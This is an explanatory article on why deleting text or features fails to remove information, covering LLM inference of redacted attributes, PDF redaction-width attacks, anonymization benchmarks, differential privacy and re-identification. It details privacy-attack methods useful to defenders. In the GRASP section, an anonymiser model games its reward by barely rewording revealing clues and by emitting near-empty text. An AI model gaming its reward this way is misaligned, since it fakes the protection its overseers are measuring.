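# Why deleting information from a model's input often fails to remove it

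## Deleting information and removing it

Deletion means taking a marked piece of text, a feature, a stored state or a component out of what a model works with. For example, a hospital blacks out the names in patient notes before a program reads them, a bank drops the column for sex from its loan data, a developer cuts a passage out of a chatbot's conversation, or a researcher switches off part of a neural network to learn what that part does. Removal is a stronger result, which requires that a specified observer can guess the deleted content no better after seeing what remains than before. Deletion is easy to do and check, but removal often fails even when the deletion was flawless.

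The simplest case is redaction, the deletion of chosen words from a text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about a bad intersection on the writer's way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, placed the writer in Melbourne because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particular to that city. If the same sentence had appeared in a letter headed "Melbourne" and a clerk had blacked out the heading, anyone who knows about hook turns could still have named the city.

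Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled attributes such as age, income and location by hand, and asked GPT-4 to infer them from the comments. It got the location right about 86% of the time. Then they ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which put asterisks in place of every location, person, organisation, event, date and number it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Some of that may be due to imperfect deletion, since the tool can only delete what it detects.

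The deletion lowered accuracy most where authors had stated an attribute outright. On the easiest of five difficulty levels, accuracy across attributes fell from 85% to 44%. On level three, where the labellers had to reason more than look things up, it fell from 78% to 64%. The paper also reports a fall from 69% to 62% on the hardest level, but that level has so few labels that the percentages must be nine and eight right answers out of 13, which is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

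### The arithmetic of a missing word

Call the deleted content S, the context that remains C, and the observer's background knowledge K. Before reading the letter, the observer gives each possible city some probability, P(S | K). Reading what is left of the letter turns this into the posterior, P(S | C, K). Removal then has an exact form:

P(S | C, K) = P(S | K), for every value S could have.

This condition comes from cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used it to define "perfect secrecy", which means that intercepting an encrypted message does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

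When the two sides differ, entropy measures by how much. Shannon had introduced it a year earlier, in his *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), as a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values.

The unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and largest when all are equally likely, so four equally likely cities carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mutual information between S and C is the average drop in entropy that comes from reading C:

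I(S; C | K) = H(S | K) − H(S | C, K).

Suppose a letter is equally likely to come from any of four cities, and it contains a clue that is seven times as likely to appear in a letter from Melbourne as in one from any of the others. The odds become 7 : 1 : 1 : 1, which is 70% for Melbourne and 10% for each other city. A second clue of the same strength raises the odds to 49 : 1 : 1 : 1.

| What the observer has read | Melbourne | Each other city | Entropy left |
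| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| One clue | 70% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| Two clues | 94% | 2% | 0.41 bits |
| The city's name | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer with the whole letter has no uncertainty about the city. Blacking out the name raises the uncertainty from zero to 1.36 bits if the letter holds one clue, and to only 0.41 bits if it holds two. Removing the information would raise it to 2 bits. The shortfall comes from the clues. Blacking out the name changes neither the rest of the letter, C, nor the link between hook turns and Melbourne, so I(S; C | K) is unchanged.

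The second clue counts in full only if it is independent of the first once the city is fixed. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses a sample text that mentions a roundabout, the sunset prayer, the price of karak tea and traffic near the "Industrial Area". The first three all fit the whole Gulf region, so each adds less than it would alone. The last is a well-known district of Doha and gives most of the information about the city. Mutual information is also an average. Shannon showed that knowing one thing never raises the average uncertainty about another, but a particular clue can still make an observer less certain. If an observer who gives Melbourne a 70% probability reads an equally strong clue for Sydney, the two cities tie at 44% and the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.54 bits.

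The same accounting applies when the model predicts something other than the deleted content. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) consider a model that predicts an outcome Q from a context made of a part G and the rest R. They prove that deleting G and rerunning the model increases its prediction loss by an average of I(Q; G | R) bits, the information about Q that G adds beyond R, plus corrections for how well the model stores and reads its context. One of their tests used a network that judges whether a location is inside an object from points sampled on the object's surface. Deleting the 300 points that covered a small feature of the shape increased the loss by 17.66 bits per query about that feature. Deleting 300 points from elsewhere on the object increased it by 0.001 bits, because those points added almost no information about the feature beyond what the rest of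 the input provided.

### Removal for whom?

These formulas all include K, so the same black bar can remove the information for one reader but not for another. For example, a reader who has never heard of a hook turn stays near 25%.

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that a published statistic discloses a value if it lets someone determine that value "more accurately than is possible without access" to the statistic (quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017). Dwork and Naor showed in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful publication can prevent such disclosure to every observer. In their example, a database gives average heights by nationality. Someone who already knows that Terry Gross, the American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian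 woman can then work out Gross's exact height.

The proof extracts a string of random-looking bits from whatever useful answers the publication provides, then uses the string to scramble the secret, flipping a bit of the secret wherever the string has a 1. The scrambled secret alone is noise, but anyone who also has the publication can recompute the string and flip the bits back. Dwork and Naor concede that such an adversary is "arguably contrived", and they do not conclude that protection is hopeless. The proof implies that a claim of removal is incomplete until it specifies what the observer already knows.

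Observers also differ in how much they can compute. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English, encrypted by swapping each letter of the alphabet for another, usually have only one solution. In his sense, a longer cryptogram already contains the message, even if a reader doesn't have time to solve it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) accounts for this by replacing the ideal observer with a family of predictors that a real observer could run. Usable information is how much the context improves the best prediction that any member of the family can make. If the family contains every possible function, this measure reduces to ordinary mutual information. If the family is more limited, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, decrypting a text increases its usable information. A redaction can therefore hold against one year's software and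 fail against the next year's, even if the document stays the same.

A benchmark for redaction therefore has to pick an observer. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) splits 514 real texts into 8,053 small statements that a reader could infer from them. An email about financing an apartment complex, for example, yields the statement that the project is in San Marcos. A sensitive statement counts as removed only if GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, can no longer infer it from the redacted text. When eleven language models masked sensitive words and phrases, they removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive statements. These scores depend on the choice of observer, and a stronger model might infer more of the statements.

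### Why language models are good at filling gaps

Shannon also studied how well people can predict text, a skill that can help a reader undo a redaction. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash and argued that the reduced text contained the same information as the original. An "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same places, could restore every missing letter. More context made guesses much more accurate. The best first guess is right 18% of the time with no preceding letters, and in a test with 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

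A language model is trained on the same exercise, using a vast amount of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the tokens available to the model when it makes a prediction are its context. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. That average cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the context, and a predictor reaches that limit only by outputting the true posterior. Training therefore pushes the model towards P(S | C, K), with K held in the weights. If the question "Which city is this from?" follows a redacted letter, the missing word becomes the next token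 to predict, and the context includes the clues on both sides of the redaction.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between positions, so the numbers at the end of the question can include information from "hook", "turn" and "commute". Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives each token's probability.

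In the city example, if Melbourne has a logit of 1.95 and the three other cities have logits of zero, Melbourne has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each. Adding another 1.95 for the second clue raises Melbourne to 94%. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, as independent evidence does, so it makes sense to ask how much one component adds to one logit. Real networks may not divide their evidence this neatly.

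### Six ways back

Deleted content can return to a model's output by six routes. They often work together.

1. Inference from context. The remaining text is related to the deleted text, as the hook turn is to Melbourne.
2. Parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. Inference needs some of this too, since a model must have met hook turns before. It is a route of its own when the model recalls the deleted words themselves, such as a blacked-out line of a famous speech. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit comments for this and found that GPT-4 had memorised little beyond a few common links and quotations.
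3. Outside lookup. A model with a search engine can look up a local detail it has never met. The human labellers of the Reddit profiles had to do this for the hardest cases.
4. Stored states. A transformer keeps a record of the tokens it has read, the KV cache, and the entries after a deleted passage have already absorbed it. Other architectures carry a running state with the same weakness. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a predictor given less than 0.2% of the numbers in such a state, and none of the text, estimated the ages of 300 authors to within 6.6 years on average. Always guessing the median age missed by 11.3.
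5. Re-derivation. If someone deletes the line "17 × 24 = 408" from a calculation, the model can multiply again.
6. Compensation by other components. This route concerns ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of a network component with zero, an average or a value from another input. Later parts of the network may offset some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

In the formula, parametric knowledge and lookup both enlarge K, and a stored state means that C included more than the visible text. Re-derivation is the extreme case in which H(S | C, K) was already zero, so the deleted line added no information to its surroundings and only saved the model work. Compensation happens inside the network and can occur even when the input is unchanged.

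A measure that removes information from one place can leave it recoverable from another. Rewriting the sentence about the hook turn doesn't remove the word "Melbourne" from a cache that already holds it. Recomputation, which means running the model again on the retained text, clears the cache but leaves the mention of the hook turn in place.

### Can infer, does infer, uses

Researchers and users tend to confuse three questions: whether deleted content can be inferred from what remains, whether a particular model does infer it, and whether the model uses it in its output. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its use with a simple example. Two systems receive the same signal, which carries one full bit about a yes-or-no outcome, yet one never errs while the other errs half the time, no better than chance.

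Researchers usually test what a model infers by training a probe, a small predictor that tries to read a variable from the model's internal states. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a good probe score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may recover only what simple features of the input already give. The paper proposes comparing each score with a floor, the best prediction from those features alone. Garg applied such a floor, computed from the input text, to four influential studies that had reported that language models internally track the locations of places, the pieces on an Othello board, the truth of statements and the demographic groups of users. Some of these claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

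Asking the model what it can infer is no safer. It may refuse to name the city it has inferred, or name something it had no basis to infer. *DAIQ* (2025) tests for such baseless guesses by asking models to guess the demographics of whoever wrote a deliberately neutral question, where the right response is to abstain. A model that answers anyway hasn't recovered any information, but its guess can still affect how it treats the person.

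Evidence is mixed on whether models use the information they infer. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models conversations containing stereotypical cues and found that the models inferred the user's demographic group from them. For several groups, the inference persisted even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. Steering the models' internal states towards the stated identity reduced the effect, which suggests that the inferred identity had been shaping the answers.

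Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found nearly the reverse in Mistral-7B, a small open model, when it predicted how demographic groups answer survey questions. Inside one attention head, the distances between groups matched real differences of opinion fairly well. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of the model's error. Someone who deleted the identity from those prompts would see almost no change in the output, but would be wrong to conclude that the model had never represented it.

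The direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase the property inside the network and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for linguistic properties such as parts of speech, and found that a model does not necessarily rely on a property to predict words just because a probe can read it easily. But this kind of deletion can also fail to remove the information. If the property survives elsewhere in the network, or a later layer can work it out again, the behaviour will not change, and the model will appear to ignore a property it depends on.

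## Reconstructing redacted words from the text around them

A redaction deletes some words but leaves the rest of the sentence. Grammar limits what kind of word can fill the gap, the topic limits which words make sense there, and a second mention elsewhere in the document may reveal the missing words. The mark that replaces them can also give clues. A "PERSON" placeholder shows the type of the missing word, a row of separate boxes shows the number of words, and the width of a black bar rules out words that are too long or too short.

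A case from 2004 combined several of these clues. The White House had released a presidential briefing memo to the commission investigating the September 11 attacks. One sentence said that an operative had told something to "an [redacted] service", with a black bar hiding which country's intelligence service it was. *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) reported how the cryptographer David Naccache and the graduate student Claire Whelan tried to identify the hidden word. They straightened the scan, which was tilted by about half a degree, identified the font as Arial and measured the bar. Naccache told *Nature* that they then went through a dictionary and kept each word that would fit the space to within three pixels.

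That left 1,530 words. The "an" before the bar cut the list to 346, according to MultiLingual's *True to type*, and the meaning of the sentence cut it to seven. Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" with high confidence, rejecting "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because those countries were less likely to have such information. Grammar alone should have excluded both, since English speakers say "a Ukrainian", but the software apparently checked for a vowel letter rather than a vowel sound. If all the words on each list were equally likely, the "an" supplied 2.1 bits of information and the meaning 5.6, leaving 2.8 bits of uncertainty.

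### Clues in the layout

Lopresti and Spitz (2005), in *Information leakage through document redaction*, described attacks on redacted documents and countermeasures. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found a much finer clue in PDF files, the width of the gap left by the deleted words. Two of the 11 PDF redaction tools they examined only drew a box over the text, so anyone could copy the words underneath. The others deleted the words but kept the letters on either side in their exact or approximate positions, so the gap could still be measured.

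Width alone often leaves many candidates for the redacted word. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide. But PDFs made with Microsoft Word's "Save as PDF" command contain more information. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from the widths in the PDF's font. Word adds up these differences from left to right along each line, and when the total gets large enough, it shifts a letter slightly to correct the error. If someone redacts a name after making the PDF, the shifts in the letters after the name still depend on the letters in the name.

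Bland and colleagues simulated redactions of American surnames in 10-point type, drawing the names according to their frequency in voter records. A surname drawn this way carries 13.1 bits of information. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, which gives 2.7 bits. In Times New Roman without any shifts, the width reveals 7.8 bits, and the best guess is right 28% of the time. With the shifts from Word 2007–2016, these figures rise to 10.8 bits and 59%. In Calibri, whose letters vary more in width, they reach 12.2 bits and 81%.

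The attack can only test names on a list. If the true name isn't on it, the software returns nothing or a wrong name. The defences are simple but ugly: converting the text to a monospaced font, deleting the shifts and rounding up the size of the gaps.

After an attacker uses the width test to rule out words that don't fit, a language model can rank the rest by how probable each one is in the sentence. *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed to early results from this combination. Redactions in plain text pasted into a chatbot have no width to measure, but a model can still use the grammar and topic to guess the missing words.

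### What masking leaves to infer

Jeon and colleagues built RedacBench, the benchmark from the previous section, out of 342 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and 36 student essays. They paired these 514 texts with 187 security policies. One protects only instructors' names, while another covers all strategic business, financial, legal and diplomatic information.

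A language model drafted the policies and the 8,053 statements, which the benchmark calls propositions, and two experts corrected the drafts. Some propositions are not stated outright in any text. If a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, for example, one proposition may be that the writer belongs to that company. Each redaction gets two scores. Security is the share of policy-violating propositions that the evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, can no longer infer, and utility is the share of harmless ones it can still infer.

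The eleven models also rewrote the texts, in addition to masking them. To rewrite a text, a model lists everything that violates the policy, then replaces those details with more general wording. It can repeat both steps on its own output. Jeon and colleagues also redacted the texts by hand. The table gives the lowest and highest security scores for masking, the highest scores for one round and for two rounds of rewriting, and the scores for two versions of the manual redaction.

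| Method | Sensitive propositions removed | Harmless propositions kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 35.9% | 85.1% |
| Masking, Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| One rewrite, GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| By hand, lighter | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| By hand, heavier | 72.6% | 57.5% |

An Enron email recommending an employee named Patti Sullivan for an award shows why masking scores so low. GPT-4.1-mini masked the name, but anyone in that office would have known who the email was about, because it still described someone who had filled in for a colleague on leave, held the scheduling group together for two months and worked seven days a week. A rewrite changed these details to "additional responsibilities" during "a colleague's absence" but kept the first names of the sender and the recipient. A second rewrite replaced those names with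 job titles.

The manual results suggest that models lose more utility than they need to. At the same utility of about 85%, people removed 63% of the sensitive propositions, while the masking model removed 36%. But these people had written the benchmark and were optimising for its scores, so an ordinary clerk would probably do worse.

The evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, wrongly rejected 1.45% of the propositions when it had the original texts, and wrongly accepted 2.62% when the researchers had removed the evidence for them. These low error rates may not hold for redacted text, because they come from clear cases where the evidence is either all there or all gone. Redacted text contains many statements that only partly survive. If "Patti Sullivan worked seven days a week" becomes "this person worked seven days a week", it is unclear whether the redaction has removed the statement.

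Estimates of how much information survives masking seem to depend on which model does the judging. GPT-4.1-mini judged that masking by GPT-4.1 had removed 36.4% of the sensitive propositions, while GPT-5, judging the same outputs, put the figure at 86.6%. GPT-5 also found only 36.8% of the harmless propositions intact, against GPT-4.1-mini's 82.0%. The more capable evaluator therefore reported less surviving information, whereas one would expect a stronger attacker to recover more. This may be because the instructions tell the evaluator to rely only on the text and never to guess, while a real attacker would use outside knowledge and guess. The ranking of methods is more reliable than any single percentage, since all five evaluators that Jeon and colleagues tried ranked masking below one rewrite and one rewrite below two.

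People also disagree about what to redact. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, compared the judgements of 85 people with its answer key. Participants agreed with 89.4% of the mandatory redactions and 94.1% of the decisions to leave text alone, but only 47.7% of the redactions that depended on context.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

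The rewriting method in RedacBench is an adaptation of adversarial anonymization, which Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced to protect personal attributes such as the writer's age or location. It works as a loop:

1. An attacking model reads the current text and tries to infer each protected attribute, explaining which clues it used.
2. A second model receives the text and these inferences, and rewrites the passages that gave the attributes away.
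3. The attacking model reads only the new version and tries again. The loop stops when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The loop evaluates a text by what an attacker can still work out from it. The older measure, which counts how many of the sensitive passages a tool found, can be badly misleading. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment whose writer was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A tool that blanks out one of these ages has found half of the sensitive passages but hasn't hidden the writer's current age. If it deletes the current age, a reader can calculate it from the childhood age and the iPhone's release date, and if it deletes the childhood age, the current age is still in the text.

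In the main experiment, three rounds of rewriting by the models lowered the attacker's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%. The 45.3% figure overstates what the text still reveals, because an attacker who had read nothing would also get some attributes right by guessing the most common answer. Participants in a 50-person study also preferred the models' rewrites to the output of conventional tools.

Repetition can make up for a weaker model, up to a point. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, seven rounds with GPT-4.1-mini slightly outperformed two rounds with GPT-5. But with the still smaller GPT-4.1-nano, a second round lowered the security score from 64.1% to 61.7%. GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped to 55.2% when it had to redact a text piece by piece, as in a live conversation, partly because a sentence can look harmless until a later one shows what it meant. Some of the drop also reflects lighter redaction,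 since the model kept more of the harmless content too.

The main drawback of rewriting is lost content. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested five levels of strictness on several commercial models. With each model, stricter rules lowered both the attacker's accuracy and the text's usefulness, although the middle levels reduced usefulness relatively little. Rewriting can also introduce falsehoods. Jeon and colleagues extracted 4,460 statements from GPT-4.1's rewrites and found that the originals did not support 150 of them (3.4%).

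The loop works best with a powerful model, but such models usually run on another company's servers, so the user has to send out the private text to protect it. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on rewrites from GPT-4o, a larger model. The smaller model does the whole job on the user's own device, at about 1% of GPT-4o's cost.

Their training runs also exposed a weakness in the stopping rule. In one variant, the reward penalised a rewrite only when the attacking model guessed correctly. The anonymiser learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough for that attacker to guess wrong. A stronger attacker could still recover the information. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh fixed this by penalising a rewrite whenever the attacker made a confident guess, whether or not it was correct. They also had to require each rewrite to be between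 half and twice the length of the original, because the model had learned to avoid revealing information by producing nearly empty text.

### Random words in place of blanks

Both masking and rewriting rely on someone, or some model, recognising the sensitive parts. Differential privacy takes another approach and adds randomness, with a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal. Let M be a randomised procedure, let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one person's entry, and let O be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if

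Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O]

for every such pair and every O. The number ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the output gives no information about which dataset went in, which is Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy applied to one entry. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of at most 2.72. An observer who thought the two datasets equally likely could then become at most 73% sure of one of them.

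This limit on the change in the odds holds whatever the observer already knows, unlike a claim of removal. But it guarantees less than removal would, because it covers only what one person's entry adds to the output. An observer may still be able to infer facts about that person from everyone else's data.

To apply the idea to text, researchers have treated each word as a small dataset. A typical method represents the word as a vector, a list of numbers, with similarly used words close together. It adds random noise to the vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. The guarantee weakens with distance, since the probabilities of any output for two possible input words x and x′ can differ by a factor of up to e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between them. The method therefore hides the general subject much less well than it hides which of several similar words the writer used.

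The budgets for individual words also add up. The Yelp restaurant and business reviews in one test averaged 209 words, so a budget of 1 per word gives a review a total of about 208. Even before accounting for distance, the permitted factor is e^208, a 91-digit number that excludes practically nothing. The method also changes each word without regard to its neighbours, so the words that survive or change only slightly all still point to the original topic.

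Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested whether a language model can use these clues. Their attacker knows which noise method the owner used, its privacy budget and roughly what kind of text to expect. The attacker finds three similar texts, applies the same noise to them, puts each noisy text with its original into a prompt as an example, and asks the model to restore the target text in the same way.

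How much of the original text can be restored depends on how strong the noise is. In one Enron email, an employee discusses a birthday weekend with friends. With strong noise on every word, the restored version was fluent nonsense about a prosciutto party. Weak noise left the friends' names and the destination intact, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a readable email using them, but also invented a trip to the mountains.

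Meisenbacher and colleagues scored how close each restored text was in meaning to its original, where 1 is a perfect match. At the strictest setting, restoration raised the average score for Yelp reviews from 0.42 to 0.62 when a method had changed only the words it rated most sensitive, but from 0.17 to just 0.24 when a method had added noise to every word.

They also trained a classifier to recognise which of 28 Enron employees had written an email. It was right 38.0% of the time on the original emails and 8.7% on emails altered by one of the noise methods. After GPT-4o-mini restored the altered emails, the classifier was right 29.2% of the time, so most of the protection was gone. After Gemini 2.0 Flash restored them, the classifier was right only 12.0% of the time.

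The owner of the text can use the same method as a defence, by restoring the noisy text privately and publishing only the result. This preserves differential privacy because of the post-processing property, by which if M(x) is ε-differentially private, so is g(M(x)) for any procedure g that doesn't consult x again. Restoration cannot add information about the original that the noisy text lacked. It only changes how much a limited reader, such as a classifier, can extract. An attacker's model brings the surviving clues together, while the owner's rewriting can discard clues before anyone else sees them.

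In some tests, restoration made reviewers much harder to identify. An attacker who had trained on equally noisy Yelp reviews identified the author of a noisy review 73.5% of the time at the strictest setting. On reviews that GPT-4o-mini had restored, a classifier trained on other restored reviews managed 25.6%. But those reviews had lost most of their value. Both before and after restoration, a program judging whether they were positive did about as well as one that always answers "positive". With a gentler noise method, restoration mostly made authors easier to identify for an attacker who had trained on clean text. Meisenbacher and colleagues also caution that the models may have been trained on these public datasets. In that case, restoration has another source of information about the original, and the post-processing argument no longer fully applies.

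### Exact strings and meanings

In some tests, models have recovered few of the redacted words. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, trained a small model to redact business documents according to rules in plain English. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fill in the blanks, and it recovered fewer than 10% of the redacted tokens.

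In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) tested a program that replaces personal details in a chatbot query with invented ones of the same type, such as a different name or a valid-looking card number. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was given the types of detail replaced and tried to recover the originals from 100 queries, but recovered none of the 196 values. When a standard tool replaced the details with labelled placeholders instead, Haiku recovered three values: one of 53 names and two of 17 places.

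These results are compatible with RedacBench's because the two measure different things. Arunagiri and colleagues counted a token as recovered only if the attacker reproduced it exactly. If someone blanks out "apartment complex" in the Enron email about financing a 134-unit project, an attacker who answers "housing development" has understood the project but scores zero. Their paper doesn't give the number of documents in the test.

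Jathanna argues that even a much larger model would have failed, since an invented value has no statistical relationship to the real one. That is true of the invented value, but the rest of the query can still reveal the real one. If someone replaces "Melbourne" with "Leeds" in a letter about hook turns, a reader can still infer Melbourne from the hook turns. The test could hardly detect this, because a language model had written the queries and made up most of the details, so a person's name often had no real connection to the rest of the text.

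The test doesn't show that invented values are safer than placeholders either. None of the 196 values were recovered, but if they count as independent attempts, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is the rate for placeholders. The placeholder tool also doesn't detect postcodes or street addresses, which Jathanna's program replaces, and an attacker may need only a postcode to recover the blanked-out city next to it.

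The results fit what entropy predicts for exact strings. Suppose a user deletes a phone number from a message that mentions the city. The city may reveal the area code, but it gives no information about the other seven digits. If all ten million combinations are equally likely, about 23 bits of uncertainty remain, and even the best language model can do no better than a random guess, which has a one-in-ten-million chance of being right. The layout helps little, since almost all fonts give every digit the same width, so a blank shows only how many digits are missing. Deleting a string like this does remove it, provided that the number doesn't appear anywhere else the attacker can look and the model hasn't memorised it.

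A meaning has far fewer plausible alternatives than a name does, and most of the surrounding text is usually about it. Judging from the text alone, the missing name in the award email could be any of thousands of surnames. The email could have only a handful of purposes, and the masked version still ends by asking the recipient to call about a "cash award".

Exact strings become easier to reconstruct when a rule connects their parts. The last digit of a payment card number is a checksum, which a fixed formula computes from the other digits to catch typing errors. If someone blanks out one digit, the formula allows only one value for it, which anyone can work out by hand. Blanking out four digits leaves 1,000 possibilities instead of 10,000.

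## Identifying people after their names are removed

Even when a surname is redacted, the text around it may still describe only one person. Someone who wants the name can look for a second source that contains it along with some of the same details, and match the two. Linking a nameless text or record to a particular person is called re-identification.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) defined the main terms. A direct identifier (Sweeney wrote "explicit identifier") is a detail, such as a name with a phone number, that lets anyone contact the person without further information. De-identified data are data whose direct identifiers have been deleted, generalised or replaced. A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a birth date, that does not identify anyone alone but can single out a person in combination with others. Sweeney used the term for the whole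 combination.

In the 1990s, most US states collected hospital records, and many shared them. The records often included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postal code), but no name. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave the same three details with each voter's name and address, so anyone who had both files could match names to diagnoses. One of the patients was William Weld, then the state's governor. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

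### How many bits single out a person

The United States had about 281 million residents in 2000, so identifying one of them took about 28 bits of information (log₂ 281,000,000). Three ordinary details about a person can provide more than that.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| ZIP code | 33,233 | 15.0 |
| Birth date (365 days, 100 years) | 36,500 | 15.2 |
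| All three | 2.4 billion | 31.2 |

Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total at 29.7 bits. This is an upper limit, because some ZIP codes have far more residents than others and there are more 30-year-olds than 95-year-olds.

Even a total above 28 bits doesn't guarantee that everyone is unique, since two people can share one combination while billions of others stay empty. If the 281 million residents were spread at random over the 2.4 billion combinations, each equally likely, about 89% would have one to themselves. Real people cluster in some combinations, so the true share should be lower.

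Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three details probably made 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million out of 248 million. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) got only 63% from the 2000 census and 61% from the 1990 census. Golle couldn't explain the gap, but suspected that it came partly from the 1990 census, whose full data could not be searched by ZIP code. Papers on language models still tend to quote the 87%. Golle's figure seems safer to use, because Golle explains the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

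The census doesn't publish birthdays, so Golle had to estimate how often they coincide. Suppose n people of the same sex and birth year live in one ZIP code. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that a given person shares theirs with none of the others is

(364/365)^(n − 1).

For the median American under 50, n is about 200, which gives a 58% chance of being unique. If the data holder keeps only the year of birth, that person becomes one of about 200 people whose records match. Across the whole population, this reduces the share who are unique from 63% to 0.2%. Deleting part of one column therefore works very well against this particular match.

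### Hiding in a group of k

A rule called k-anonymity makes this kind of protection measurable. According to Sweeney's *k-anonymity*, a release satisfies the rule if nobody can distinguish a person's information from that of at least k − 1 others in the release. The publisher decides which columns are quasi-identifiers, then deletes or coarsens their values until every combination in the release occurs at least k times.

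Sweeney's 2000 paper contains a table of 12 patients. Six are Black and six are white, and seven are men and five are women, but only one is a white woman. If race and sex are the quasi-identifiers, the smallest group has one person, so k is 1, and a neighbour who knows she is in the table learns that she has hypertension. If the publisher deletes the race column, the smallest group is the five women, so k rises to 5.

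The same table shows a weakness of the rule. Two of the patients are Black women born in 1965 who live in the same ZIP code. If the publisher shortens the birth dates to years, nobody can tell their records apart. But both women have hypertension, so someone who knows that a woman of this description is in the table still learns her diagnosis without finding out which record is hers.

A bigger problem is that the publisher has to know in advance which details an outsider could find elsewhere. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed what can happen when an outsider might know any of the details. In 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The records contained films, ratings and dates, but no names. A colleague might still know a few films that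 a subscriber had watched, and different colleagues would know different ones.

Their method scored each record by how well it matched what an outsider knew about a subscriber. It gave rare films more weight, so a film with 100 ratings counted two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. It accepted the best match only if that match scored clearly higher than the second best. An outsider who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Knowing two ratings and their dates to within three days was enough to single out 68%.

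In those tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the outsider's knowledge from the Netflix data itself. They also tried real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, and found two matches. Each fit so much better than the next candidate that coincidence is very unlikely, but they could not confirm either match. They called this test a proof of concept, and it doesn't estimate how many subscribers an outsider could have named.

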